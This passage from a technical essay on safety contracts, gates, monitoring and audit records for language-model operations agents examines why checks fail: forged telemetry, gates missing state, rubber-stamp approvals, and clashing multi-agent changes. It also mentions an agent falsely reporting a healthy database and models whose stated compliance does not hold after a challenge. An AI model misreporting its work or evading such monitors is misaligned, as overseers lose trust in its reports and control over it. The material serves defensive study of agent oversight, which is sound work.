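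They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" approach, which is meant to justify confidence in the model itself through training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination. They grant that both have merit and that real systems will combine them, but object that the trustworthiness approach often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed.

The best reply is to accept their argument but question the target, because many operations tasks carry only everyday risks. If an agent handles 24 slow-checkout incidents a year, a violation rate of 1 per cent means about one violating run every four years, and most such runs would give the shop some minutes of slow service. The team can support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent with 299 independent clean runs. Those runs are not enough for a cloud provider whose agents handle 10,000 incidents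 a day, since the same rate would produce 100 violations daily. Nor are they enough for an agent that can alter the customer database, which could do irreparable harm with its first violation.

For those cases the contract can rely on the gate instead of the model. A rule that `roll_back` accepts at most eight machines is a few lines of code, and engineers can check it for every possible input. They then don't need to show that the model tries to roll back nine machines less than once in a million runs, because the call would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend this approach, but it works only where someone has been able to write the rule. Whether the agent blamed the right component, or chose a permitted action that will make matters worse, still depends largely on the model, and the only evidence for that comes from testing. Engineers can multiply the agent's failure rate by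 the gate's to get a very small combined rate only if the two fail independently.

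## Why an operation can fail although every contract was satisfied

A run can satisfy every clause of the checkout contract and still leave customers unable to buy anything. False assurance is a verdict that a run satisfied its contract when the operation was in fact unsafe. Bilal and colleagues include a false-assurance rate among the measures for future studies. One way to define it is

$$\Pr(\text{operation unsafe} \mid \sigma \models C_k).$$

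If 950 of 1,000 runs satisfy the contract and 19 of those 950 harm the shop, 2 per cent of the runs that satisfied the contract were harmful. To find those 19, the team needs evidence from a source other than the monitor, the gate and the metrics, because the runs passed all three. Testers know which faults they planted, but in production the team may have to rely on complaints and sales figures.

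The causes fall into four groups: false evidence, a gate whose model leaves something out, an engineer who approves without reviewing, and changes that are safe separately but not together.

### When the evidence is false

The evidence clauses test whether a measurement is present, recent and about the right service, but not whether it is true. Metrics can be incomplete or out of date, and an attacker who controls a device can inject misleading logs and counters. The AIOpsDoom study tests this kind of manipulation on operations agents. Most of the other evidence on agent security in Bilal and colleagues' survey comes from agents outside operations.

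They propose checking whether different kinds of signal agree. Let $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$ be features computed from the metrics, the request traces and the logs:

$$\text{Consistent} = \mathbf{1}\{d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta\}.$$

The function $d$ measures disagreement, for example as the largest normalised gap between two signals. The result is 1 if the disagreement is at most $\delta$, a limit the team sets from clean data before testing any attacks.

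For the checkout, each feature could be the 99th-percentile response time on version 212. Suppose the metrics give 640 milliseconds, the request traces 655 and the logs 610. The largest gap is 45 milliseconds, about 7 per cent of the average, so the signals pass if the limit is 15 per cent. If an attacker changes only the metrics, to 210 milliseconds, the gap grows to about 90 per cent of the average. The agent must then find further confirmation or continue with less authority.

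The check can't detect an error that affects all the signals in the same way. Suppose one program on each machine, the collector, produces the metrics, request traces and logs, and reports a request only once it has finished. A card company changed its payment interface at 14:05, and only version 212 supports the new one. After the agent rolls back the canary machine, every payment made there with that company's cards hangs, and the collector never reports it. All three signals show a fast canary, so the agent extends the rollback to the other machines, and soon nobody can pay with those cards.

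Agreement between signals can be much weaker evidence when their errors share a cause. If each of three signals is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are wrong together one time in a million. But if half of each signal's errors come from the shared collector, all three are wrong together about 0.5 per cent of the time, or 5,000 times as often.

The best remedy is a measurement that doesn't depend on the collector, such as the card company's own count of completed payments or a test purchase from outside the company's network. These measurements are slower and sparser than ordinary metrics. One test purchase a minute gives only five during the canary, enough to detect a complete failure but not a small slowdown. The team should list the programs, clocks and network links that its signals share, so that it can choose measurements that don't depend on them.

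A strict consistency check also gives attackers a way to stop the agent. Someone who can't forge all three signals may still be able to make them disagree, and the agent would then hand over every incident. The team should test how often manipulated signals cause a wrong repair and how often they prevent a correct one.

### When the gate's model leaves something out

A gate is sound if every change it allows satisfies the conditions it checks. To check the invariants $\mathcal{I}$ for an action $a$, it has to predict $x \oplus a$, the state that results from applying $a$ to the current state $x$. The prediction comes from a model of the shop, which may differ from the shop itself. Bilal and colleagues name four ways in which a sound gate can still allow a harmful change:

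| Cause | Checkout example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| State missing from the model | Version 211 applies a tax rate that expired at noon, and no clause mentions tax | Compare a sample of orders from both versions |
| Stale evidence | A colleague took two machines out of service after the gate last read the list, so a batch of eight leaves 10 machines instead of 12 | Lock the list and read it again just before the change |
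| Defect in the checker | The gate counts machines that are still starting as in service | Submit changes that the gate should refuse |
| Failure of the tool | `roll_back` reports success on a machine that still runs version 212 | Read the version from the machine itself |

Ordinary engineering can largely deal with the last three. The tax error is harder to prevent because nobody can list every condition a shop depends on. Even a proof that the new state satisfies $\mathcal{I}$ doesn't show that $\mathcal{I}$ includes all of those conditions.

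The team therefore needs some checks that don't use the gate's model. A canary can reveal a problem nobody thought to write down, provided the team measures more than response times. Bilal and colleagues want studies to report how often verification before a change catches violations that monitoring during it misses, and vice versa. Suppose a tester submits 200 harmful changes. The gate stops 150, monitoring catches 40 of the other 50, and 10 get through. Each of the 40 may suggest a new condition for the gate to check, and the team can use the 10 to find where it needs a new measurement.

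### When an engineer approves without reviewing

For changes that need approval, the contract requires a record that someone with the right authority approved the bundle. An engineer who is woken at night and has already approved 30 similar requests that week can produce that record in a few seconds, without properly checking the bundle. Bilal and colleagues list fatigue, automation bias (a tendency to accept what a machine proposes), misplaced trust, time pressure and unclear ownership as reasons why approval may fail. When several teams are involved, each engineer may assume that someone else has checked the unfamiliar part.

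Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong. The engineer reads 30 per cent of all proposals carefully, noticing 80 per cent of the wrong ones among them, and approves everything else. The engineer then stops 24 per cent of the wrong proposals. Of 500 proposals, ten are wrong, and seven or eight of those go ahead. A better agent may make the problem worse, because engineers have less reason to read carefully if they find an error only once in several hundred requests.

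Careful reading doesn't help if the bundle contains false evidence. In the card example, the engineer would see the same fast canary results that the gate checked and could reasonably approve the rest of the rollback. The team shouldn't treat the gate and the engineer as independent safeguards when both depend on the agent's measurements.

The effects probably differ between engineers and between autonomy levels. Bilal and colleagues suggest that junior engineers benefit more from an agent's guidance but are less able to spot a plausible mistake. Experienced engineers may notice subtler errors, but long explanations interrupt them more. After months without a problem, people working with a closed-loop controller may stop following what it does and then intervene too late.

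The survey, whose search ran to 28 August 2026, found no study mainly devoted to the long-term human factors of an operational language-model agent. Some studies asked the engineers responsible for incidents whether an agent's diagnosis seemed correct or readable. LUMI asks network operators to confirm its interpretation of their instructions. This work does not measure whether reviews get worse over months of use or whether engineers lose the skill to diagnose faults themselves. Concern about both comes mainly from older research on automation, such as Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

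A team can start by reducing the number of approval requests. An engineer has more reason to read a request if they get three a week instead of 30 and each one shows the failed checks and remaining doubts first. Bilal and colleagues also recommend regular exercises without the agent, training on recorded incidents, and audits in which engineers reconstruct why a change was made.

The team can measure review quality by adding wrong proposals to a drill in which the execute tools are disconnected. If engineers catch 14 of 20, the detection rate is 70 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 per cent. Engineers who know they are in a drill will probably read more carefully than usual, so the real rate may be lower. The team shouldn't count approval as strong protection until it has measured a detection rate.

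### Changes that are safe separately but not together

Bilal and colleagues distinguish network conditions (such as reachability), service conditions (such as response time) and conditions on the rollout. A change can satisfy one kind and violate another. For example, a repair may reduce errors but slow some requests so much that clients resend them and overload other services.

Conditions of all three kinds can also hold when checked separately but fail in the running system. In this constructed case, the checkout agent is rolling back a batch of eight machines, and a second agent plans to restart a faulty switch that connects five of the other machines. The afternoon's traffic needs 12 machines.

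| Time | Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 14:23:00 | The checkout agent proposes its batch | 12 of 20 machines stay in service: allowed |
| 14:23:02 | The network agent proposes the restart | The checkout stays reachable through 15 machines: allowed |
| 14:23:05 | Both changes start | Seven machines can serve customers |

Seven machines can answer only about 1,170 of the 2,000 requests that arrive each minute, so about 830 requests wait or fail in the minute before the batch returns.

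Both traces can satisfy their contracts. The batch is within the limit of eight, and the deployment software still counts the five machines behind the switch as in service because they are running. Giving the network agent its own minimum of 12 machines wouldn't help, since its change alone leaves 15. If the two changes are $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathcal{I}(x \oplus a) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \mathcal{I}(x \oplus b) = 1 \quad\text{do not imply}\quad \mathcal{I}(x \oplus a \oplus b) = 1.$$

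Database engineers call a similar problem write skew. Two transactions read the same data, and each makes a change that would be valid by itself, but together the changes break a rule.

A shared reservation system can prevent this. Every gate must reserve machines from a single counter before it allows a change. The shop has eight machines to spare, so if the checkout agent reserves all eight, the network agent's request for five fails until those machines are back in service. The counter must be based on how many machines can serve customers, not how many are running.

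Reservations also need an expiry rule, or an agent that crashes could block the others. Two agents that each hold something the other needs could still wait forever, a deadlock that Paduraru and colleagues count as a coordination failure. Making each agent reserve everything it needs in a single step avoids this. Reservations work only for resources that someone has recognised as shared. Where the team isn't sure what is shared, it can let only one agent at a time change a service and the systems that service depends on, although this slows repairs.

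### Does safety require three layers?

A check can also miss a problem because it runs before the relevant information exists. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that agents need three separately certified layers. The autonomy envelope is part of the middle layer. The robot example in the table comes from the paper, and the last column adapts the layers to the checkout.

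| Layer | Available information | Service robot | Checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Instruction, policy and the user's role | Reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on | May this agent roll back the checkout? |
| Operational | Also the observed state of the world | Block a room during a clinical procedure | Are metrics arriving, and is version 211 in storage? |
| Functional | Also the course of the action | Limit the arm's force during a handover | Is the canary fast, and can 12 machines serve customers? |

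Two runs can have the same instruction and the same plan, but one happens on a normal afternoon and the other during a metrics outage. A check based only on the instruction and the plan must give both runs the same verdict, although only one is safe. Two runs can also start in the same state, and the canary may then fail in only one of them. No check before the change can distinguish these two runs.

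Bensalem and colleagues add three requirements. Authorisation must come before execution, because many actions are irreversible. A check on the state of the world must use observations, and a check on the course of an action must use what actually happens during it. They consider every way of merging two of the three stages and argue that each merged design either breaks a requirement or still carries out the stages one after another inside a single component.

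#### Combining the layers' probabilities

Each layer has a contract whose guarantee holds with a certain probability, and each guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The chain rule gives the probability that all three hold:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}.$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when the other two do. If all three factors are 0.99, the result is about 0.9703. A team that knows only the separate probabilities can use the Bonferroni bound:

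$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge \max(0,\ p_U + p_O + p_F - 2).$$

If each of the three layers succeeds with probability 0.99, the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.97. This holds whether or not the layers fail independently, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01$. The probability could be as high as 0.99 if all three layers fail on the same runs. In this calculation, all three must succeed because each covers a different kind of safety, so none is a backup for another.

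Bensalem and colleagues also offer a tighter "lower bound", which adds the probabilities that two layers fail together. It is actually an upper bound, because it does not subtract the probability that all three fail together. In their illustrative table, this bound is 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826. The chain rule, which is also exact, gives 0.857 in the same table, so the inputs are inconsistent. A team should use the Bonferroni bound instead.

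The chain rule may add little if the team can test the whole system. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the user guarantee holds 990 times, the operational guarantee in 980 of those, and the functional guarantee in 970 of those. Then

$$\frac{990}{1000} \cdot \frac{980}{990} \cdot \frac{970}{980} = \frac{970}{1000},$$

which the team could have found by counting the safe runs. The separate factors are still useful for finding out where runs fail.

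#### What the argument establishes

The argument shows that a single check at one moment, such as a filter on the engineer's instruction, isn't enough, but not that a system needs three separate layers. One monitor could check the plan, then each call, then each result as the change proceeds. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, so no working single-component system could refute their claim. They want visible boundaries so that auditors can examine each layer and estimate its reliability separately. That is a good reason to prefer separate layers, but it doesn't make them necessary for safe operation.

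The number of layers, three, depends on how safety is divided into kinds. During the checkout repair, the comparison, the approval, the canary and every batch each provide new information, and someone could draw a boundary at any of these points. The boundary between the first two layers is also unclear in operations. Whether policy permits a rollback can depend on whether a ban on changes is in force or a colleague is deploying, so checking authorisation can require observing the system.

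The functional layer was designed for robots. One of its methods, a control barrier function, uses equations of motion to make the smallest correction that keeps a command safe. No equations describe a checkout as accurately, so this method doesn't transfer directly. Checks during execution are still needed, because nobody can know at 14:15 how fast the canary will be at 14:20. The rollout duties in $U_k$ already serve this purpose. `roll_back` also corrects an unsafe command when it divides a call for 17 machines into batches of eight, eight and one. An analyst that changes nothing doesn't need this layer.

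Having three layers wouldn't prevent most of the failures described above. False metrics would corrupt the operational layer's estimate of the world. The framework also covers only one agent, so it wouldn't coordinate the rollback with the switch.

#### Objections and open problems

Bensalem and colleagues consider training safe behaviour into the model a useful complement to contracts but doubt that it can replace them, because certification needs explicit, testable claims. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where possible but expect only probabilistic ones for the whole system, since both the model's output and the environment vary.

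Running three checks also takes time, so Bensalem and colleagues limit the framework to agents that plan over longer periods than the checks require. A checkout repair with a five-minute canary fits that limit. They acknowledge that a layer could achieve perfect safety by blocking everything, and they have no theory of how to balance safety against completed work. They do cite VeriGuard, which reduced successful attacks to nearly zero without a large loss of completed tasks.

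Estimating the probabilities is an open problem. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so standard methods for independent observations don't apply directly. Combining layers also increases the uncertainty. If each of three layers has an estimate of 0.99 with a margin of 0.01, the Bonferroni bound could be as low as 0.94. And if each interval has 95 per cent confidence, the team can be only 85 per cent confident that all three are correct. Keeping 95 per cent confidence overall requires about 98.3 per cent for each layer. This raises the number of independent failure-free runs needed to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate in a layer from 299 to 408.

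If several layers use the same language model, one misunderstanding can make them all fail. Different models may help only partly, because they often share much of their training data. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a separate model of the system's dynamics. For the checkout, ordinary deployment software could do the same job.

They also want contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually, instead of becoming void, when an assumption is slightly wrong. This would require a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which nobody yet has for language models.

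### When several agents share a service

Two agents can both satisfy their contracts and still undo each other's work. Suppose the closed-loop controller turns off a discount flag because it slows the checkout. A marketing agent, whose contract requires advertised discounts to work, turns the flag back on. Both agents have reached their goals, but the checkout is slow again. This would stop after one round, because the controller's contract requires a handover if the fault returns within a day. Without that clause, the agents could keep changing the flag until one reached its daily limit. A test for stalled runs wouldn't detect the problem if it were applied to each agent's trace separately, because every run finishes successfully. The team needs a monitor that checks all traces together for repeated reversals of the same setting.

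Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which the contracts of agents in a chain combine into a guarantee for the whole chain. In a chain, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In operational terms, the conditions mean roughly this:

| Condition | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Interface compatibility | Can the next agent use what the previous one produces? |
| Assumption discharge | Does something ensure that each agent's assumptions are true? |
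| Governance consistency | Can the agents follow all their rules at the same time? |
| Recovery independence | Can one agent recover without disrupting another's recovery? |

The discount agents fail governance consistency because one set of rules requires the flag to be off and the other requires it to be on. The theorem doesn't apply to them directly, since they work side by side instead of in a chain, but its conditions are still a useful checklist.

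The checkout and network agents might pass the same checklist, because their rules don't conflict and neither uses the other's output. The team would discover the danger only if the checkout contract stated the assumption that nobody else takes machines out of service during a batch. Assumption discharge would then require something, such as the reservation counter, to make that assumption true.

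Agents can also pass false claims to each other. Suppose a search agent's database query times out, but the agent reports that the database is healthy. The planner then rules out a database fault and proposes a rollback. Paduraru and colleagues suggest measuring the share of claims that influence later actions but have no supporting evidence in the trace. If two of a report's 20 claims are unsupported and the planner uses one of them, the share is 5 per cent. The error can still be serious when the share is low, because that one claim may have justified the whole change.

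Bensalem and colleagues propose another layer for systems with several agents, which would trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. This would help against an agent that passes on an attacker's orders, but the search agent had proper authority and was wrong. For the checkout, the evidence clause should accept only tool call results. The planner can use another agent's message to decide where to look, but it must query the database itself before ruling the database out.

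## Changing models, changing levels and auditing the contract

Evidence that an agent satisfies its contract comes from one model, with one set of tools, working on one version of the system. All of these change, sometimes without the operations team making or noticing the change. When the team learns of a change, it has to decide which evidence still counts and how much authority the agent should keep in the meantime. Months later, an auditor has to work out whether those decisions were sound.

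### Which changes undo earlier evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A piece of evidence $e$ supports the agent's authority at time $t$ only if

$$\text{Valid}(e, t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the checkout team recorded 299 clean runs in August. In October the report is still genuine and free of errors, so it is valid. If the provider has replaced the model since then, the report describes a different agent and no longer applies.

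Evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests under assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions, even though the model, tools and credentials haven't changed. The first big sale after the August tests could likewise break the assumptions behind the checkout agent's tests.

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, so Shajari records which evidence depends on which assumptions and rechecks only what a change affects. He tested the mechanism with a simulated broker. Those tests don't show that a team can list all the dependencies of a live service. For the checkout, a first list might look like this:

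| Change | Clauses to recheck | Signal that should trigger the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Evidence, budgets, stop rules, and the estimated rate of satisfaction | A new model identifier or prompt hash in the trace; a worse result in the scheduled replay |
| Changed tool | Tool list, gates, rollback deadlines, and the formulas that read the tool's results | A new tool version or argument list; unfamiliar error codes |
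| Altered telemetry | Sample sizes, age limits, canary triggers and latency conditions | An edit to the collector's settings; request counts that disagree with the load balancer's |
| New system layout | Invariants, batch and canary sizes, risk scores and the list of critical services | A change in the machine inventory or the service map |

The gates are missing from the first row because they run outside the model.

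Small changes elsewhere can break a clause that nobody has edited. The limit of eight machines per batch assumes that the shop has 20 machines and needs 12. If the company cuts the pool to 16, a permitted batch of eight leaves only eight in service, so the limit has to fall to four. If the company records only one request in ten to save money, a canary machine needs 50 minutes to collect 500 measurements, which conflicts with the 45-minute limit just as light traffic does at night.

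Major updates to the documents a model retrieves should also trigger retesting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests after these updates and after changes to the model, the prompts or the way the system ranks documents. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for drug development, also counts changes to the software that coordinates the agent's steps as a trigger.

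### What happens when the model changes

A company that replaces an agent's model usually keeps the agent's instructions, rules and stored memories, and expects the same behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in 5,760 runs. They gave three open-weight models the same description of a compliance-minded assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure. Each model first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an action in a workplace scenario, and chose again after someone challenged the decision.

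| Model | Strong stated commitment | Complied after the challenge | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% of runs | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points, not significant |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points, not significant |

Every model promised to comply in every run, so asking a new model whether it will follow the contract is useless. The last column matters as much for operations, because a team may have spent months refining a prompt that works well on one model and does almost nothing on its successor. Kang and colleagues also tried telling the models that their infrastructure had changed but their values had not, and this made no significant difference.

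The differences between models are less certain. Gemma's compliance rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than GLM's (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 6.2) and 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's (0.1 to 5.3). The second interval almost includes zero, the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and the 96 test items came from only 12 scenarios. The models also picked from a list of options, which is much simpler than repairing a service.

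Kang and colleagues found no significant difference between GLM and DeepSeek, but that is too little evidence for their conclusion that swapping one for the other preserves the agent's behaviour. Their interval for this pair runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so compliance could still have fallen by 3.5 points. A checkout team should decide beforehand how large an increase in violations it can tolerate, and accept the new model only if the whole interval lies below that limit. Running both models on the same incidents makes the comparison more precise.

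Some models change without getting a new name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a safe-encoding test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure, but this was one failure in a small manual trial, and ordinary variation between runs explains it equally well. In the same trial, some models wrapped their output in extra objects or added text around the code, either of which could stop a gate from parsing a tool call.

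*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible, logging its identifier with every decision, and replaying recorded faults on every update. The software that validates the agent's actions determines whether the update passes, because two correct repairs may be worded differently. Since a provider can change a model without notice, the checkout team should also replay the faults on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and occasionally add new incidents so that nobody tunes the agent to a fixed set.

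*Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as the provider releases a new model version and reinstate it only after it passes the tests again, with no waiver for agents in the top two risk tiers. For the checkout, full suspension seems excessive. While the tests run, the team can remove the agent's execute tools and let it keep investigating as an analyst, provided it passes a quick check that it still reads the data correctly. Engineers would then go without automatic rollback for a few days but still get the agent's diagnosis.

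### Rules for raising and lowering a level

A good record at one level doesn't show that an agent meets the next level's contract, so promotion tests must use the new level's contract. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes this a design rule and requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. The paper presents the rule as an engineering choice and doesn't derive it.

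*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of each skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation, and the agent can never promote itself. The system demotes the agent automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for coding agents, with automatic demotion if, for example, a model upgrade worsens a monitored score. Before an agent may deploy code unattended, *Soei* requires a log that others can replay and a mechanism that withdraws the permission when results get worse.

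The unequal treatment makes sense because one error can do more harm than the other. If the checkout team demotes a sound agent, an engineer has to approve some flag changes by hand, but if it leaves a faulty agent in place, the next incident may take down the shop.

#### The "autonomy governor" draft

Zagarella (2026) states the asymmetry as a control rule in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires in February 2027 unless Zagarella renews it.

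The rule adjusts how much assurance an action needs before it may proceed. In the draft, the requirement ranges from letting the agent act alone, through having a person confirm what the agent has drafted, to blocking the action until a person authorises it. A failed check immediately raises the requirement by one step. The requirement may fall by one step only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for several evaluations in a row.

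The draft lets the user choose the numbers. Suppose the checkout team applies the rule to the controller that turns off feature flags, evaluates the rule after every run, and all earlier runs passed. The requirement falls one step after three consecutive evaluations in which more than 90 per cent of the last four runs passed. The count of evaluations restarts after each change of step.

| Run | Result | Passes in last four runs | Requirement for the next run |
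|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 4 | Agent acts alone |
| 2 | Fail | 3 | Engineer confirms |
| 3–4 | Pass | 3 | Engineer confirms |
| 5 | Fail | 2 | Blocked until authorised |
| 6–8 | Pass | 3 | Blocked until authorised |
| 9–10 | Pass | 4 | Blocked until authorised |
| 11 | Pass | 4 | Engineer confirms |
| 12–13 | Pass | 4 | Engineer confirms |
| 14 | Pass | 4 | Agent acts alone |

Two failures move the agent down two steps, and it needs nine passes in a row to regain them. If the checkout slows down twice a month, that takes four and a half months. The team could speed this up with test runs, though a test may not predict behaviour in service. The passes from runs 6 to 13 may not predict it either, because a person was supervising every change.

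The draft is inconsistent about what raises the requirement. In one passage, a single failure is enough and no smoothing is allowed. In another, the requirement rises when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold. If that threshold were 60 per cent, the failure in run 2 would have no effect, because three of the last four runs passed. The requirement would first rise after run 5, and the agent would be acting alone again after run 11. A team that adopts the rule has to choose one reading, and for actions on a live service the single-failure reading is safer.

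Even so, a single step is too little for some failures. An agent that extended a rollback after 488 requests instead of 500 and one that skipped the canary would both move up one step. After a failure like skipping the canary, the team should remove the execute tools at once. It should also relax limits automatically only to lift a temporary restriction, and require a signature before the agent gains authority it has never held.

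#### Slow decline

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a related rule in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. The rule computes a readiness score from trust, stability and risk. It lowers the agent's level at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, and raises it only after three good observations in a row. They compared it with a symmetric rule that needs three observations in either direction. For each rule, they counted how long the agent had more authority than its score supported during a decline phase of 20 intervals.

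| How the score declined | Fast-down, slow-up rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 intervals | 9.8 intervals |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The asymmetric rule handles sudden faults extremely well. It does worse than the ordinary rule when performance declines gradually, because no single drop is large enough to trigger it. The test used synthetic scores and no actual agent, but this weakness follows from the rule itself. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but haven't tested it.

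Zagarella's single-failure trigger reacts to any failed check, so it doesn't have this exact gap. But an agent can get worse for months without failing a check. A diagnosis that used to take five read calls might take 11, still under the limit of 12, or engineers might begin to correct half of the agent's proposals. The team should compare such figures with a fixed baseline from the original tests, because a comparison with last week would miss the trend.

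#### Demotion during a run

An agent can be demoted while an approved change is still queued. Shajari handles this by numbering each state of the agent's authority. In his example, a trading order is approved under number 41, and new evidence then lowers the agent's limit and advances the number to 42. The component that submits the order compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. `roll_back` should make the same comparison before each batch. If a demotion interrupts a rollback, the deployment software has to bring the checkout to a safe state without the agent.

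### The records an auditor needs

Bilal and colleagues propose six kinds of record in a shared format. The last column shows each one filled in for the checkout run examined earlier, in which the agent extended the rollback 12 requests too soon.

| Record | Contents | Checkout run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Tool and version, arguments, time, pointer to the result, error code | `roll_back`, one machine, 14:15:30 |
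| Evidence pointer | Source, trust class, time of measurement, identifier of the query or row | Comparison of versions, 14:13:50 |
| Change | Structured difference, scope, list of targets | Version 212 to 211 on 18 named machines |
| Approval | Approver's role, decision, and the bundle they reviewed | On-call engineer accepted at 14:15:20 |
| Rollback | Triggers, time limits, actions, and queries to confirm recovery | Return to 212 within two minutes; not triggered |
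| Audit log | Hash-chained events that link the prompt, policy and other records | One entry per event, latest hash stored elsewhere |

The team should add the model identifier, the contract version and the agent's level to the record of each decision. An auditor can't work out the level afterwards from the agent's condition. In Shihab and colleagues' simulation, agents with the same readiness score could be at any of up to four levels, depending on their history. Zagarella's draft has optional fields for the level, the risk that drove the decision and whether the check came before the action.

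If every company records traces in its own format, an auditor needs new software for each one, and researchers can't compare the traces. Several people have proposed formats through the IETF, but none is a standard. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session about a possible working group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. Work continues in individual drafts. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) updated *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* in September, and *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies a package of records for regulators to inspect. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, would reuse existing standards such as OAuth, which many services already use to delegate access.

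### Signed receipts

A hash chain protects the log but doesn't explain why the gate allowed an action. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that issues a signed receipt for each decision so that an outsider can repeat it. The system derives a verdict on every proposed action from each of three sources: the permissions delegated to the agent, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and a description of what the action does on the target system. It then applies the strictest verdict. For example, if the agent may launch an advertising campaign but the owner's rules require review, the action waits for a person to review it.

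The receipt contains the action, the three judgments, the outcome, and the exact versions of the permissions and rules behind them. The agent signs it first. The AgentBound service then signs the whole record, including the agent's signature, so a later edit to either part makes verification fail. An auditor checks the signatures, retrieves the recorded versions of the rules and runs the decision again. If the rules yield "review" but the receipt records "permit", something went wrong.

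For the checkout, this would settle which version of the canary rule was in force at 14:21, but not whether the inputs were true. If the receipt records a change as affecting two machines when it affects 18, the replay reproduces the same mistaken verdict. A company that holds both signing keys could also forge the whole receipt. Kaul and colleagues assume that the keys stay safe, that no action can avoid the check, and that receipts go to a log nobody can rewrite. They have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results.

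The receipt also records only the decision, and software could still send a different request from the one the gate allowed. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, addresses this with two records. A permit fixes the exact bytes of the authorised request, and a closure record contains a digest of the request that the software recorded as sent. If the authorised request named one machine and the request recorded as sent named nine, the two records won't match. The auditor still needs the deployment system's own records to find out what happened on the machines.

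### What records alone can establish

With complete records, an auditor can confirm the order of events, the limits, the approvals and the gate's decisions, and check whether the test evidence applied to the run. If the test report covers one model and version 3 of `roll_back`, but the trace shows another model or version 4, the company granted the authority on evidence about a different agent. Comparing the report with the trace takes minutes and may be the most useful check an auditor can make.

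It is harder to prove that the log is complete, because an intact chain shows only that nobody removed an entry after the software wrote it. An action that bypassed the logging software would have no entry. The auditor should therefore check that the log has an entry for every change the deployment system lists as made with the agent's credentials. A change without an entry means either that the logging failed or that someone else used the agent's account.

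Records can't establish that a measurement was true, that the engineer understood the bundle, or why the model chose one action over another. A model's written explanation is another output to check against the trace.

### Who answers for the contract

The deployment's owner is responsible overall, but Bilal and colleagues also want the records to name the on-call operator, the people with authority over each affected system, and whoever is responsible after the incident. They suggest that deployments involving several teams have a matrix showing which team controls which tools and policies.

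The person who answers for the checkout service, such as the head of the checkout team, should own the contract. The engineers who build the agent can draft the clauses, but they have an interest in showing that the agent passes. The database and metrics teams should approve the assumptions about their own systems, because they will know when those assumptions stop being true.

Someone will eventually need an exception to the contract. During an outage, for example, an engineer may want the agent to use five-minute-old metrics because nothing newer exists. The contract should name who can grant exceptions, and each exception should state the clause, reason, scope and expiry time. The agent must not be able to grant an exception, and neither should the person whose change needs it. Bilal and colleagues propose logging emergency bypasses separately from ordinary approvals. The team should also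 exclude runs with exceptions from its satisfaction rate, because otherwise it could raise the rate by granting more exceptions.

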